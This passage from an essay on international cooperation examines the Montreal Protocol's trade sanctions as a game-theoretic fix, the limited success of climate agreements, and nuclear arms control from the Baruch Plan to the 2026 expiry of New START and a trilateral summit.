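If the United States had cut CFCs alone, its benefits would have been about 65 times its costs. Estimates that put a price on deaths many decades away are very uncertain, but even if this one overstated the benefits fifty-fold, they would still have exceeded the costs. The United States was therefore in a harmony game. It had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and a few other countries had done the same.

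Without scientific knowledge, the United States wouldn't have known that it had anything to gain. But the same knowledge gave other countries weaker reasons to act. Poorer countries wanted cheap refrigerators and had less money to spend on preventing cancers decades later. Companies could also have moved CFC production to any country that stayed out of the agreement.

To deal with this, the protocol's members agreed to stop trading CFCs, and certain products that contained them, with countries that didn't join. Suppose, for example, that ten countries can each make a cut that costs 3 and gives every country a benefit of 1. If all ten make the cut, each gains 7. A country that drops out alone gets 9, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If members and outsiders stop trading, and each lost trading partner costs a country 0.5, then dropping out while the other nine are members brings only 4.5. But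 the first country to join loses all nine partners, and joining is worthwhile only if at least seven others join too.

The trade restrictions turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which countries need assurance that enough others will join. The protocol provided this assurance by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. From 1990 there was also a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Barrett and Dannenberg regard the trade restrictions as a good example of the enforcement countries need when fear of the danger isn't enough.

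Cooperation under the Montreal Protocol was easier because substitutes for CFCs turned out to be affordable and a small number of companies made most of the gases. We can't tell how well the protocol would have worked without these conditions.

### The climate

Governments also share a large body of science about climate change, but they have cooperated much less. One reason is that a country pays the full cost of its own emissions cuts and receives only part of the benefit. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide did about $190 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers a tenth of the damage gains only $19 by not emitting that tonne, so a selfish government would refuse a cut that cost $20.

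The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has compared the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, under which rich countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. He used estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. This helps explain why the United States cut CFCs eagerly but never ratified Kyoto. It doesn't show that cutting emissions was a bad idea for the world, because the estimate covers only one modest treaty and later research has generally found more damage from warming. Before the Kyoto negotiations finished, the American Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries. Canada ratified the treaty but announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and faced no penalty.

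Governments also don't know exactly where the worst dangers begin, despite sharing the same science. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the 2°C limit countries adopted at Copenhagen in 2009 isn't a threshold scientists have found in nature. A year later, negotiators were already discussing 1.5°C. One estimate puts the carbon dioxide concentration that could cause the great ice sheets to collapse between 350 and 550 parts per million, and the air now contains more than 420. This uncertainty looks much more like the 100–200 version of the experiments than the 145–155 one.

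Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. As in the laboratory, the pledges don't add up to the goal, and Hurlstone and colleagues expect the actual cuts to fall short of the pledges. They note that players who face an uncertain threshold still contribute more than players who face none, so the fear of a dangerous limit has probably done some good. Even so, the United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

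Invention has probably done more to change the payoffs. Solar panels cost about a tenth of what they did in 2010, so a country may now build them to save money, whatever its neighbours do. This counts in favour of intelligence, since engineers can sometimes make cooperation the cheaper choice. The ozone treaty's trade measures are harder to copy for carbon, because producing almost anything emits some and a boycott would hurt everyone who joined it. The European Union has begun more narrowly, by charging importers from 2026 for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods.

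### Nuclear weapons

After August 1945, no government could doubt what an atomic bomb would do to a city. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control every dangerous use of atomic energy. The authority would inspect all countries, and no country could veto the punishment of those that broke the rules. The United States would give up its few bombs once the system was working.

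The Soviet Union proposed instead that every country first ban and destroy its bombs, and then discuss inspection. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own research while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Each side could understand the bomb and still have reason to reject the other's plan. Both may also have hoped to gain an advantage, and historians disagree about how seriously either government wanted a deal. The American plan had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

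By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, most of them far more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The United States and the Soviet Union knew that a nuclear war would be a disaster for both, and neither started one. But fear of such a war gave them little reason to stop building warheads, because storing them did their owners little harm.

Governments gradually agreed on limits to nuclear weapons. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) lists bans on some kinds of nuclear test and on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, followed by treaties between the two superpowers. The early bans mostly covered weapons that nobody urgently wanted or activities that were easy to detect. The 1963 test ban, for example, left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections.

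Some agreements required a bargain over something else. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by CNA, an American defence research organisation, describes how such a bargain made the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 possible. The United States had been planning a nuclear force to share with its NATO allies, and the Soviet Union feared that this would bring West Germany closer to having a bomb. Between 1964 and 1966, the two countries worked out an arrangement that kept existing nuclear sharing in Europe but denied West Germany a nuclear force of its own. Both then had a reason to support a treaty against the spread of the bomb.

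Verification also improved. By 1972, when the first agreement to limit long-range missiles was signed, both sides could count each other's launchers from satellites. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* (2026), this declaration helped create the conditions for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and a 1991 treaty that made large cuts. But Reagan had said much the same in 1982 without any such result. By 1987 the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted to spend less on weapons and was willing to let foreign inspectors into Soviet bases. These changes probably explain the treaties better than any new knowledge about nuclear war does.

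The last of these treaties, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the two largest arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too, but President Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China.

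China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads and may have about 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia have about 4,000 each. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) adds that Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France. The governments therefore agree about what a nuclear war would do but disagree about whose weapons to count. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off that Thomas Schelling first identified, between the shared gains from a deal and each side's wish for the best possible terms. The Russian newspaper Kommersant made a similar complaint in August in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026), which reported that there was still no dialogue.

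The Kremlin was still waiting for arms control talks in late September (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Officials had little hope of a major deal, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The three leaders repeated the sentence from 1985 and promised to discuss ways of reducing the danger, but Mint reports that they set no timetable and did not commit to reducing their arsenals. Verification may also be harder than it was in the 1980s. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* warns that some new technologies could threaten nuclear forces and are very difficult to monitor.

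### Eighty years of survival

Three cases are too few to show how much each cause contributed, especially when they differ so much. They also didn't involve a danger that was certain to kill everyone at once. CFCs and greenhouse gases do their damage slowly enough for governments to change course, which they couldn't do after an accident that caused extinction.

Like a run of safe tests, eighty years without a nuclear war is weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of war had been 1% every year since 1945, the world would have had about a 45% chance of avoiding one for eighty years. At 2% a year, it would have had about a 20% chance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that it is too much to expect deterrence to work without fail for another eighty years.
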